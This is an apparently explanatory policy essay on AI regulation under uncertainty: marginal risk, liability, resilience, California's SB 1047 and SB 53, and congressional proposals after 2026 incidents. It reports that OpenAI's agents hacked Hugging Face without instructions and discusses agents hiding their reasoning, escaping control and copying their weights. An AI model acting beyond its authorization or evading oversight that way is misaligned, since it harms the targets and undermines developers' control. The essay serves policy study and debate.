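That disagreement has since narrowed. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

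### Marginal risk and existing law

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep their existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk AI adds to what those systems already pose. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and 12 can with an AI model. The marginal risk is the extra two, and a policy based on attributing all 12 to AI would target the wrong problem.

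Casado notes that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He does not measure what unnecessary rules would cost. Fortune (2024) quotes him as acknowledging, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

The safe use of GPT-2's successors up to 2024 is good evidence about those models but weaker evidence about more capable ones. The concept of marginal risk works best when a person uses AI as a tool. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked, so there was no human attacker whose success without AI could serve as a baseline. Outsiders often can't estimate marginal risk without information that only the developer has, which is an argument for disclosure.

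a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* says that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should still apply when people use AI to break the law, and that lawmakers should add rules only where those laws fall short. Some cases support this. Without an AI law, Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misled, and a court fined lawyers who cited court decisions invented by AI.

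Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a startup worth $50 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The average loss to society is $10 million, but the company's is at most $50,000, so liability gives it little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, though insurers would struggle to price it without knowing how often AI systems fail.

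Existing law may also leave gaps when an agent acts without instructions, since US computer crime law depends on someone's intent. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Such liability would still be ex post regulation, but Congress would have to pass a new law.

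### Resilience and unreliable estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call the idea of estimating such a probability "not meaningful" because there is no past data to check an estimate against.

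They have a point, but lawmakers don't always need a precise estimate. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 can both support the rule. But the calculation won't resolve a disagreement between someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in a million, and neither can prove the other wrong.

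Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, whatever their source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they wrote that hospitals, schools and power grids need help finding and fixing flaws in their software, and that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen orders better. These measures would also protect people from dangers unrelated to AI.

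They contrast this with "extraordinary" interventions, which have some or all of three features:

- The government acts on harm it anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- The restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse.
- The executive bypasses the normal legislative process, for example through an emergency order.

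The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification should be. They also expect restrictions on powerful models to help only briefly, because models that anyone can download are just months behind the best ones. Governments would then have to restrict more and more to keep the same level of protection.

But a few months could matter if defenders used them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders could help. They also admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government has not done well. Their argument depends on AI changing society gradually. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If that prediction is right, hospitals and power grids may not have time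 to adapt.

### Do small failures warn of catastrophes?

A robotaxi that drives into floodwater and an agent that hacks a company both show that tests can miss dangerous behaviour, but the two failures have different causes. The robotaxi handled an unusual situation badly, and a more capable car might not have made the same mistake. The agents at Hugging Face caused harm because they were good at hacking, so more capable agents might do more damage. Evidence that AI systems are brittle is therefore a poor basis for predicting that they will escape human control.

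Even among similar failures, small ones are a poor guide to how often large ones will happen. Suppose 1,000 incidents each cause at least $1 million in damage. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, about one of the 1,000 will cause at least $1 billion. If they become 30 times rarer with each tenfold increase, the expected number is 0.04. A regulator with few records of severe incidents could not easily tell which pattern holds.

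Large accidents can also have different causes from small ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated falling personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A company could likewise reduce its chatbot's everyday errors and learn nothing about whether it can contain its AI agents.

The agent incidents of 2026 are more relevant to catastrophic risk. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two ways experts interpret them. Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Cybersecurity specialists mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions.

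Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but that controlling more capable agents will require new research. They also see some support for their "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. They note that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and that the public reacted strongly to incidents that did little damage.

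Others agree that the attack was a useful warning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares it to the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 to measure the size of the internet. Because of a bug, the worm overwhelmed about 6,000 computers, roughly 10% of those online. Within weeks, Carnegie Mellon University announced a Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate responses to future attacks. The essay concludes that governments should build up their ability to respond before they prohibit types of experiments.

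The same history also supports acting early. The first response team had four part-time workers, and a working international network took more than 15 years to develop. If AI agents become much more dangerous within a few years, governments would need to start building response capacity well before they have conclusive evidence.

The attack also lacked a crucial part of many catastrophe scenarios. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy their own weights to other computers. They kept running on OpenAI's hardware, which is why the company could stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as one sign of a growing risk, and ranks such risks on a scale from normal operation to a fundamental breakdown of control. The scale helps describe how serious an incident was,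 but it doesn't show that an incident at one level makes the next level likely.

Future incidents could help settle the dispute. If escapes largely stop once companies adopt known security methods, the cybersecurity specialists were probably right. If agents keep getting around those methods and become better at hiding it, the case for restricting their development will be much stronger.

### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

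SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, combined process and substantive regulation. Developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm.

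Opponents argued that there was little scientific evidence for such dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, and covered them whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. But he wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

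Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and signed the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, discussed the evidence dilemma and built on the first *International AI Safety Report*. It favoured transparency, incident reporting, independent assessment and protection for whistleblowers, much as Casper and colleagues had.

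Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It kept the vetoed bill's provisions on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Removing the most restrictive parts probably made the law easier to pass.

The compromise may have excluded some of the evidence that both sides wanted. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way nobody had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That definition might have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 is narrower and mostly requires that someone has already been harmed.

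### Positions after the summer of 2026

The agent incidents changed some minds. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking. They now want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how those companies manage risk. They still reject the idea that an agent outside its developer's control is inherently catastrophic.

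Some leaders of AI companies went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier" because he was concerned that safety work was falling behind. According to the newsletter *AI #185*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that alignment was not keeping up with capabilities and that developers needed to find ways to cooperate and slow down.

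By autumn the two sides agreed on much. Casper, Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan had all supported more transparency and outside scrutiny of AI companies. But Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May that even these shared ideas had not led to concrete federal action. Congress remained divided after the summer's incidents, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that President Trump still opposed regulation.

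Several proposals had support from both parties. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating another.

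Two proposals in the House of Representatives show what is still in dispute. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, six members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. This is process regulation, and most researchers on both sides could probably accept some version of it. The other proposal, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt an AI model. Supporters of early action could defend it as a way to stop an agent before it causes serious harm. Those who want strong evidence first would ask what the government must show before using that power and how quickly a company could challenge the decision.
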